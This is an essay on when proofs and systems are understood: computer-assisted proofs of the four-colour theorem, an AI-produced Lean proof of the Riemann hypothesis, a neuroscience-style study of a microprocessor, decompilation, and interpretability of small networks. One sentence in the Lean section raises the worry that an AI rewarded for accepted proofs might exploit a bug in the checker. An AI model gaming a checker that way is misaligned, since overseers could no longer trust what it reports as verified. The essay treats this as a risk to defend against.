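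Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In Teller's view, a mathematician's argument does not become a proof in some new sense because a reader finds it too hard to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that using the computer introduced an empirical element but denied that this was new, since anyone who does a long sum by hand also relies on having made no mistakes. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only *a posteriori*, and added that a computer's report may deserve more trust than a person's.

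Tyler Burge thought that a computer which carries out our own methods of reasoning is a resource like memory. In his view, we may rely on it unless we have grounds for suspicion, and what we learn is as much a matter of pure reason as it would be without the computer. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends this view by considering how mathematicians use memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having established a lemma that morning and carry on, without first testing whether human memory is reliable. The next step rests on the remembered reasoning.

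Unlike Tymoczko, Stuart Shanker, drawing on Wittgenstein, denied that Appel and Haken had proved anything. He held that a proof must let us grasp the law that connects its steps, and that they had only described an experiment. Secco and Pereira answer that the description of the program supplies the law, because anyone could in principle follow it by hand, given enough time. This seems right, and Shanker's conclusion is hard to believe in any case.

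These replies largely refute the claim that mathematics has become experimental, but they don't address Tymoczko's remark that even a full printout of the computer's work would not be of much use to mathematicians. A large enough team of readers could check the proof from a printout, so his remark suggests that mathematicians are missing something besides a check. Secco and Pereira point out that he used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean verifying each step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole proof.

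### Copying a proof and seeing why it works

*"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (Floyd, 2023) sets out Felix Mühlhölzer's reading of what Wittgenstein meant by calling proofs surveyable. On this reading, he meant only that people can easily reproduce a proof and decide with certainty whether they have copied it correctly, much as they would with a picture. Mühlhölzer says that surveyability in this sense has "nothing to do with understanding", or at least with mathematical understanding.

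Even this modest requirement depends on notation. Floyd prints a row of ten strokes beside a row of eleven, and nobody can tell them apart at a glance, though the numerals 10 and 11 are easy to distinguish. Wittgenstein was interested in a larger case, the *Principia Mathematica* of Whitehead and Russell, where proofs of simple arithmetical facts run to thousands of symbols. To use such a proof, people have to count its variables or find some other shorthand, which requires mathematics beyond the proof itself.

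People usually want a proof to show them why the theorem is true, as well as being something they can copy reliably. Seeing why is closer to what Wittgenstein wants from a good representation in section 122 of the *Investigations*. Either is possible without the other. A clerk can verify a page of algebra line by line with no idea what it is for, and a reader who has followed the account of charges and swaps above knows how Appel and Haken's proof works without having checked any of the configurations.

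Secco and Pereira say that someone in this reader's position can survey the proof "globally", because that person sees why the steps are enough to establish the theorem. That is useful, but it is less than knowing why the theorem holds. The plan explains why 1,482 successful checks would prove the theorem, but not why every check succeeded. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like a "monstrous coincidence". Robin Thomas helped produce a simpler proof in the 1990s, with 633 configurations, but still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

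### Dominoes on a damaged board

A small puzzle shows what may be missing. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them all?

One way to find out whether dominoes can cover a board with two opposite corners removed is to try every arrangement. This is quick on a four-by-four board. If the top left and bottom right corners are missing, the top right square must share a domino with the square to its left or the one below. These two cases are mirror images, so it is enough to check the left. Each of the next four dominoes, working round the edge, has only one place to go, and then a square in the middle has no free neighbour, so the covering is impossible. Anyone can copy and check this proof, but it is no help with the full-size board, where the same search branches again and again.

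Now colour the squares black and white in the usual way. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The argument takes three sentences and works for every board with an even number of squares along each side. It also shows what made the task impossible, because removing one black and one white square leaves the numbers equal. (On the ordinary chessboard a covering then always exists, though proving that needs a further argument.)

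The question did not mention colours, so a person working on a plain wooden board would have to think of them, just as someone given the full table for the twenty-input XOR would have to think of odd numbers.

Not every long proof can be replaced by a short one like the chessboard colouring argument. Appel and Haken recall that in the 1930s logicians discovered theorems that can be stated briefly but whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write down. Appel and Haken thought that every correct proof of the four-colour theorem might need a computer.

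Fifty years of further work have not settled the question. In March 2026, a team from Denmark, Canada and Japan posted a new proof that uses 8,202 configurations, far more than its predecessors. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), earlier proofs concentrated on unusual spots in a map, whereas this one also finds reducible configurations in "flat" regions, where every country has six neighbours. Many of these can be removed at the same time without interfering with one another, so the number of steps needed to colour a map of *n* countries falls from about *n*² to about *n* log *n*. The longer proof taught mathematicians more about maps, so length is an unreliable guide to how much a proof explains. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, still wants a proof without a computer and says he will "never stop thinking about that".

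### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for processes whose steps people cannot follow. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes a process as opaque when a decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process. When a reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either, Schliesser replied that it depends on who is responsible for what. The owner's ignorance matters little if a repairer can trace the fault.

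Appel and Haken's computation was opaque by this definition even to them, because nobody followed all of its steps. Yet they knew exactly what the program was doing. Duede and Davey capture the difference with two notions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know the rules it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out those rules. The program was transparent in both ways. (Duede and Davey slip in saying that it tested whether certain graphs could be coloured with four colours. It tested configurations for reducibility, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

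Transparency of this kind does not let people predict what a program will do. In 1975 an earlier program that Appel and Haken later discarded began combining the tricks they had given it into strategies they would not have thought of.

Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that was trained to recognise which graphs can be coloured with four colours and has never been wrong. Mathematicians would have strong evidence for its next answer, but only the sort they have for the word of a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. Duede and Davey attribute the network's opacity largely to its huge number of dimensions and its nonlinear arithmetic. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the 1976 computation was also far too large to follow. The important difference is that Appel and Haken had a description of the method, while the network's users have none. If researchers worked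 out the network's algorithm, the network would meet Duede and Davey's standard without anyone tracing a whole run.

They also propose a way round the difficulty, in which the opaque system writes out a full formal proof and a simple program checks each inference as a person would. Mathematicians can then know that the theorem is true, even if they cannot read the proof and do not know how the system found it.

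### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians were already using such checkers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The four-colour theorem has had a formal proof since 2005, so people now need to trust only the small core of the checking software, not the programs that test configurations.

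On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

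A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they had established:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
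3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last two need special care when an AI has written the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had set out the tests eight days earlier. It took seriously the worry that Lean had recently contained a bug affecting its soundness, and that an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit another. Using several checkers removes most of that worry, because they are unlikely to all share the same flaw. People surveyed only the statement and the checking software, which are tiny compared with the proof.

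None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought a Lean certificate was the strongest check available but expected mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. On the day the communities certified Alpöge's proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Although a person could hope to read Masullo's draft, it gave far less reason to believe the hypothesis than Alpöge's proof did.

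Some mathematicians would not say they know a theorem on these terms. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, discusses an earlier batch of OpenAI results in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes what Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied a proof and convinced himself. Duede and Davey would reply that a transparent checker does our own reasoning for us and is no more an authority than a notebook. Their argument is stronger on the question of whether a theorem is true. Friedman is right that studying a proof gives a mathematician something a certificate cannot, but it need not be greater certainty.

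In December 2026 OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, is false. One uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, a mathematician who now works on the proof assistant Lean, had helped to invent. The other takes a different route, and was the only one Lean had checked. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the lasagna proof might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on a Lean version of it.

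The length of Alpöge's proof is also less informative than it looks. He first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. He made no effort to keep the proof short because he had decided that he could not produce anything readable anyway.

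Mathematicians could shorten the proof by deleting whatever the argument does not use, which takes work but no new concept. They could also find an idea that simplifies part of it, as two colours do for the chessboard, and this might shrink thousands of pages to a few. Until they have tried both on the Riemann hypothesis, they cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from the theorem and how much from their concepts, though they already know the theorem is true. A similar question about length arises when researchers try to write proofs about neural networks.

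## A microprocessor and compiled programs: systems whose design is known

People who study a computer chip can compare their findings with its design, because engineers created it and textbooks explain how it works. Mathematicians have nothing similar to compare Alpöge's proof with, because they do not know what a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a 1970s processor with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains, then compared their results with the design.

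### The chip and the games

Versions of the MOS 6502 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's games console. A team of enthusiasts dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch, in which the voltage on one terminal controls the current between the other two. The team's simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run commercial games, and Jonas and Kording could use it to read the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated the chip as an animal and Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three of its behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each game without player input.

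They hoped to recover something like the textbook account of how the processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, such as an instruction to add two numbers. A decoder turns it into signals that switch on the parts the instruction needs. Registers, which hold eight bits each, supply the numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and the result goes into a register or back to memory. A clock signal synchronizes these steps. The arithmetic unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

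### What each method found

To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced transistors on one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. A transistor can be necessary for only one game because that game, while starting up, uses an operation that the others don't. The games are programs stored outside the processor, and no part of the processor is devoted to any of them. Someone with such results from a brain might still report finding transistors specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games, and Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading".

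Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing varies with some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they show have no direct connection with it. The transistors' activity and the picture probably both change from one stage of the game to the next.

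The wiring was more revealing. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), sorted the transistors around three registers into types using only their positions and connections. One type holds data between clock ticks, two others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another connects the registers to a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but the researchers needed the original schematics to identify them.

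Jonas and Kording found only weak correlations between pairs of transistors in a sample of 64, as neuroscientists often do between neurons. Despite these weak correlations, a model that treated the transistors as independent did badly at predicting how many would switch on together. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms resembling brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect, but when the chip was running the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

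Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns. One followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. All three signals are important parts of the design. However, they could identify these signals only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

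### Why complete data were not enough

Many of these results are accurate, but none of them includes the concept of an instruction. Most of the analyses relate single transistors, or patches of silicon, to a game, but it is instructions that connect the transistors to the game. A register, for example, is a group of transistors, and what it does at any moment depends on the instruction the processor is carrying out.

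Neuroscientists who fail to explain a brain can reasonably blame noise or the small number of neurons they can record. Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data on a chip that is tiny compared with a brain, so they blamed the methods. More data of the same kind would have given them more tuning curves without explaining how the chip works.

They suggested three things that might have helped. Experimenters could control exactly which code the chip was running, data analysts could look explicitly for hierarchy, and theorists could supply better ideas of what to look for. They wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the whole failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. That goes further than the study did, since better experiments might have produced the theory.

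Work on other chips provides good evidence that knowing what to look for helps a lot. Hardware security researchers often start with a bare list of logic gates and connections, which has no meaningful labels, module boundaries or hierarchy (*Highway to HAL*, 2019). *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) presents a program that looks for the registers in such lists. A register is a set of one-bit stores that usually share a clock, exchange data with the same neighbours and sit close together, so the program looks for groups with these features. Across nine designs, including processors, its groupings scored an average of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the designers' own. It scored 0.93 on the largest design, which had 22,203 one-bit stores, each made of several transistors.

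Jonas and Kording's wiring analysis also used positions and connections, on a far smaller chip. Xu and Pagliarini started with whole gates, which was an advantage, but the more important difference is that they had the concept of a register. They got it from engineers, as did everyone else who understands the 6502. According to *Hanson's Block Diagram*, the classic diagram of the chip's parts came from the designers' blueprint.

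### Is a game a behaviour?

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), by the neurologist John Krakauer and colleagues, accepts that the methods failed but objects to what the study calls behaviour. It argues that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is only a fragment of activity, and that even a full record of a real game would not have helped, because nobody had a hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first note how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip meets those requirements.

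Such an engineer would learn a lot about Donkey Kong but little about the 6502. The arcade version ran on a different processor, so the game cannot determine the chip's design. A general-purpose processor's natural behaviour is to carry out an instruction, and a game mixes enormous numbers of instructions. Jonas and Kording knew that short programs written for the purpose might separate these operations, but they used games because neuroscientists can't run custom code on an animal. Games are therefore a poor way to learn about a processor but a fair imitation of neuroscientists' position. Researchers who study neural networks can choose any input, so they need not work under this limitation.

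Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different doubt, which does apply to networks. Nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules, and if it can't, the textbook account of a chip is the wrong model of a successful explanation.

Disabling one part at a time can also miss the contribution of parts that can substitute for each other, a problem that isn't specific to games. Suppose either of two parts is enough to earn a score of 100. Removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, avoided this by disabling parts in many combinations. They gave each part its Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In the example, each part's Shapley value is 50.

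They tried this on a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders, which scored 337 on average against 148 for random play. Silencing one particular neuron hardly changed the score, although cutting that neuron's connection to itself lowered it more than any other single cut. When they silenced neurons in combinations and calculated Shapley values, the same neuron was the most influential in the network. This was an improvement on silencing neurons one at a time, and they went on to examine how the neuron worked. But a Shapley value is only an element's share of the score, and a complete list of such shares for the 6502 would still contain no description of its registers.

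### From machine code back to source code

People who reverse engineer software have the designers' concepts from the start. A programmer writes source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Here is a small function in the language C:

```c
/* Add ten points for every coin. */
int final_score(int score, int coins) {
    return score + 10 * coins;
}
```

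A compiler for a modern desktop processor can reduce it to three instructions:

```
lea eax, [rsi + rsi*4]
lea eax, [rdi + rax*2]
ret
```

The processor receives the score in a register called `rdi` and the number of coins in `rsi`. The first instruction computes five times the number of coins, the second doubles that and adds the score, and the third returns the answer. The comment and the names are gone, and so is the number 10, because the compiler used a faster way to multiply. In larger programs, compilers also merge functions and rearrange loops.

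A decompiler works backwards and might produce this:

```c
int sub_1040(int a1, int a2) {
    return a1 + 10 * a2;
}
```

The arithmetic can be recovered from these instructions, but they don't show whether `a2` counts coins or enemies. A person has to work that out from the rest of the program, for example by finding that the number goes up whenever the player touches a coin.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked Itay Yona, an expert in software reverse engineering, how he works. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that experts rarely try to decompile a whole program. They try to think as the programmer did, make educated guesses and examine only the parts that matter. For example, if code that handles image files calls a block full of floating-point multiplication, that block probably decompresses the image. This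 works because programmers use common methods that experts know.

### Rebuilding video games

Some hobbyists try to reconstruct the whole program through "matching decompilation", which means writing source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original game. A contributor writes a version of one function, compiles it with the compiler and settings that the studio used, and runs a program that compares the result with the original byte by byte. If every byte matches, the new function does exactly what the original did. Otherwise, the contributor can see which bytes differ, change the code and try again.

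The work used to take years for a game of moderate size, even with several active contributors. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI models such as GPT-6 Astra had made it far quicker. AI agents are well suited to work that can be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics, because they can test thousands of attempts without waiting for a person to judge them.

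Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that the website decomp.dev had tracked decompilation projects since 2024, with progress bars to encourage the volunteers. On 15 October the site's administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it was closing. Encounter agreed that AI greatly speeds up decompilation when people guide it and review the code, but complained that people were taking over volunteers' unfinished projects and completing them with AI, and that decompilation had become "a hollow numbers game".

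The numbers can overstate how well a program is understood, because comparing bytes doesn't check whether the names are right. If we rename `score` and `coins` in the function above to `lives` and `enemies`, it still compiles to the same three instructions and passes the check. A perfect match guarantees that the code is right, but someone who wants to understand the game also needs the right names.

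Even so, the obstacle to rebuilding these games was mainly complexity. The hobbyists knew to look for functions, variables and loops, because the original programmers had written in those terms. They were short of time, and AI did the labour. It also supplied some of the concepts, since the models had learned from a great deal of source code. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, had a small system and all the data they could want, but their methods made no use of the engineers' concepts.

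### Is a trained network like a compiled program?

Interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, suggests that a network's weights correspond to a compiled program and its architecture to the processor that runs it. In his comparison, activations correspond to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction across many neurons corresponds to a variable.

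The comparison with programs gives Olah a good reply to one version of the complexity diagnosis. No one could list what a program does for every possible input, but people can still understand the program because its code is so much shorter than the list. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are very large too, and people often understand those eventually. Olah expects a network to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program, and he does not promise short explanations.

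The comparison is weaker for variables. A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory into pieces that each mean something, and Olah thinks doing the same for activations is the central task of interpretability. In ordinary programs the division is often obvious, partly because programmers chose layouts they could follow. Nanda notes that software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, while finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

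In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah identified the most serious difference between compiled programs and neural networks. Developers turn their goals into source code and then compile it, while training turns a goal directly into weights, with "never anything like source code in the middle". A decompiler tries to recover source code that once existed. Interpretability researchers hope to write an equally useful description of a network, but no designer's version exists to show that this is possible.

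Researchers also cannot run an equivalent of the byte-by-byte check on a trained network, because no compiler turns a proposed explanation back into the network's weights. They have to compare outputs and the effects of interventions instead. Agreement on these can leave a great deal undecided, as it did for Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network.

Because ordinary trained networks have no source code to check an explanation against, *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that carry out an algorithm chosen in advance, with weights and activations similar to those of ordinary networks. Researchers can use them to test whether a method for finding circuits finds the right one, as Jonas and Kording recommended for neuroscience. A method that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that passes might still fail on a network whose organisation came only from training,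 since the test uses algorithms that people wrote.

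## Small networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers also study small networks trained on tasks that mathematicians understand completely. Training alone organises these networks, so researchers have no design to check an explanation against, but they can run each network on every possible input. If size were the main obstacle to explaining neural networks, these should be easy to explain.

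### Addition on a circle

A meeting that starts at ten o'clock and lasts three hours ends at one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a prime number. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training examples and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. The network soon memorised the examples but failed on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

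The network had learned to place numbers on circles. A number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network holds the cosine and sine of this angle for both inputs, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

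It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5, which is the position of 1, at 30°. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, opposite 1 on the clock, scores −1.

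The right answer's neighbours score nearly as high as it does, and with 113 numbers on the circle the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. Using more circles widens the gap, because the numbers come in a different order on each. For example, on a second circle where each hour takes up 150°, the candidates 0 and 2 score −0.866. When we add the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1. The trained network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

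The evidence for this account is unusually good. The weights that first encode the numbers were appreciably large at only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of *k*), and later parts of the network used five of these. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which means the parts that the explanation ignored had been making the network slightly worse.

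The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the network built up the circular method gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its results on new pairs hardly improved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers that were no longer needed.

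This network has more than 200,000 weights, but a description of what they do fits on a page. Using sines and cosines makes the description shorter, just as using the concept of an odd number shortens a description of the twenty-input XOR. Mathematicians had been using sines and cosines for this sort of purpose for two centuries.

### The clock and the pizza

Not all networks trained to add use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they named the Clock. Another transformer, whose attention could not vary with the input, also placed the numbers on circles but then processed them differently.

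The Clock has to multiply the cosine of one input by the cosine of the other, which attention makes possible. Without attention, a network can still add numbers and take absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The altered network worked with the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 and the midpoint between 0 and 1 both lie inside the circle in the direction of 15°. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints are on one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on another line, at 30°. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza.

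Its weak point is the centre. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formulas for the scores show the same thing:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. The altered network's scores did depend on the difference between the inputs in this way. It got 32.8% of pairs right with only one of its circles left and 91.4% with three, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

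After isolating a circle in the altered network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock would have found the circles, the frequencies and a formula that explained three quarters of the variance, and might well have dismissed the rest as noise.

Most of the networks were neither clean Clocks nor clean Pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others placed the numbers along lines or on looping curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study. Their account therefore covers only some networks, even among those of the same size that learned the same task.

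### Two explanations of shuffling

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. When we combine several members in a row, the result must not depend on which neighbouring pair we combine first. One member must leave any member it is combined with unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it.

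The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Here the order of the shuffles matters. With four cards laid out as 1234, swapping the cards in first and third place and then reversing the row gives 4123, but reversing the row before swapping the cards in those places gives 2341.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine members of several groups, and proposed that they all use a generalised version of the circular method. Their central concept is a representation in the mathematical sense. This assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each member of the group, so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the members. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the proposed method has three steps:

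1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate *c*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is largest when *c* equals *ab*.

For addition on a clock, the matrices rotate the circle and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the earlier score. For shuffles of five cards, the trace of the most important representation is the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. A candidate's score is therefore the number of cards it puts in the same place as the right answer, minus one.

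Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores of a network trained on shuffles of five cards, and removing the remainder did not increase the loss. They also recovered the matrices for *ab* from the hidden units almost exactly. They found the same general method in networks trained on seven groups, although networks with different random starting weights used different representations.

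In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same network design and reached a different conclusion. Their central concept is the coset. The shuffles that leave card 5 in place form a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining each of them with one fixed shuffle gives a coset, such as the set of all shuffles that put card 5 first.

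Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on one input to a number that depends on the other, then replaces a negative total with zero. Stander and colleagues noticed that these two numbers took only a few values, one for each coset. This is useful for checking, for example, whether two shuffles in a row move a card from a given starting place to a given final place. The first shuffle moves the card to some middle place, and the second must then move it from there to the final place. In one of Stander and colleagues' examples, a unit encodes the five possible middle places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and uses the same numbers with opposite signs for the other, so the two numbers add to zero exactly when the middle places match.

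If the places do not match, the total may be positive or negative. The unit outputs zero for a negative total, as it does for a match, so the network needs a partner unit with the signs reversed. If either unit fires, the card did not go to that final place. With a pair of units for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place, the output layer can identify the whole shuffle.

This explanation predicts that the network should improve if its units take absolute values instead of replacing negative totals with zero, because each unit would then detect every mismatch without a partner. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. When Stander and colleagues made the change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

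Stander and colleagues looked for signs that the networks multiplied matrices, and found none except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well. The number of cards that a candidate puts in the right place equals the number of these cosets that contain both the candidate and the right answer. Counting shared cosets and taking the trace give the same scores apart from a constant, so the output scores can't show which method a network uses.

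### The corners of a tetrahedron

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had made correct observations about individual hidden units, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. The matrix account did not explain how units that can only add and cut off at zero multiply matrices. The coset account was too permissive. Many encodings of the middle places cancel whenever the places match, but some also nearly cancel when the places do not match, and a network that used one of those would perform badly. It also explained little about the output weights and nothing about the biases.

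Wu and colleagues found a structure that contains both matrices and cosets. If a regular tetrahedron has a card on each corner, every shuffle of the four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. A matrix describes each of these movements, as in the account by Chughtai and colleagues. The movements that carry one particular corner to another particular corner form a coset. Wu and colleagues extracted such a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on shuffles of four cards. For five cards, the corresponding figure has five corners and needs four dimensions.

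In a complete circuit of this kind, the network has at least one hidden unit for every ordered pair of corners, which makes 25 for the five-cornered figure. This requirement explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one four-dimensional representation far more often than another. The matrix account could not explain the difference, since the matrices were the same size. The representation learned less often needs a figure with at least ten corners, and therefore at least 100 units.

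### Turning an explanation into a proof

It isn't obvious how to check whether an account like this is complete. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account did not fit, and still got results in the direction the account predicts. They therefore used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

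The aim is to prove that a particular network gives the right answer on at least a certain percentage of inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact percentage but requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of these checks. We can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the proven accuracy is to the true accuracy.

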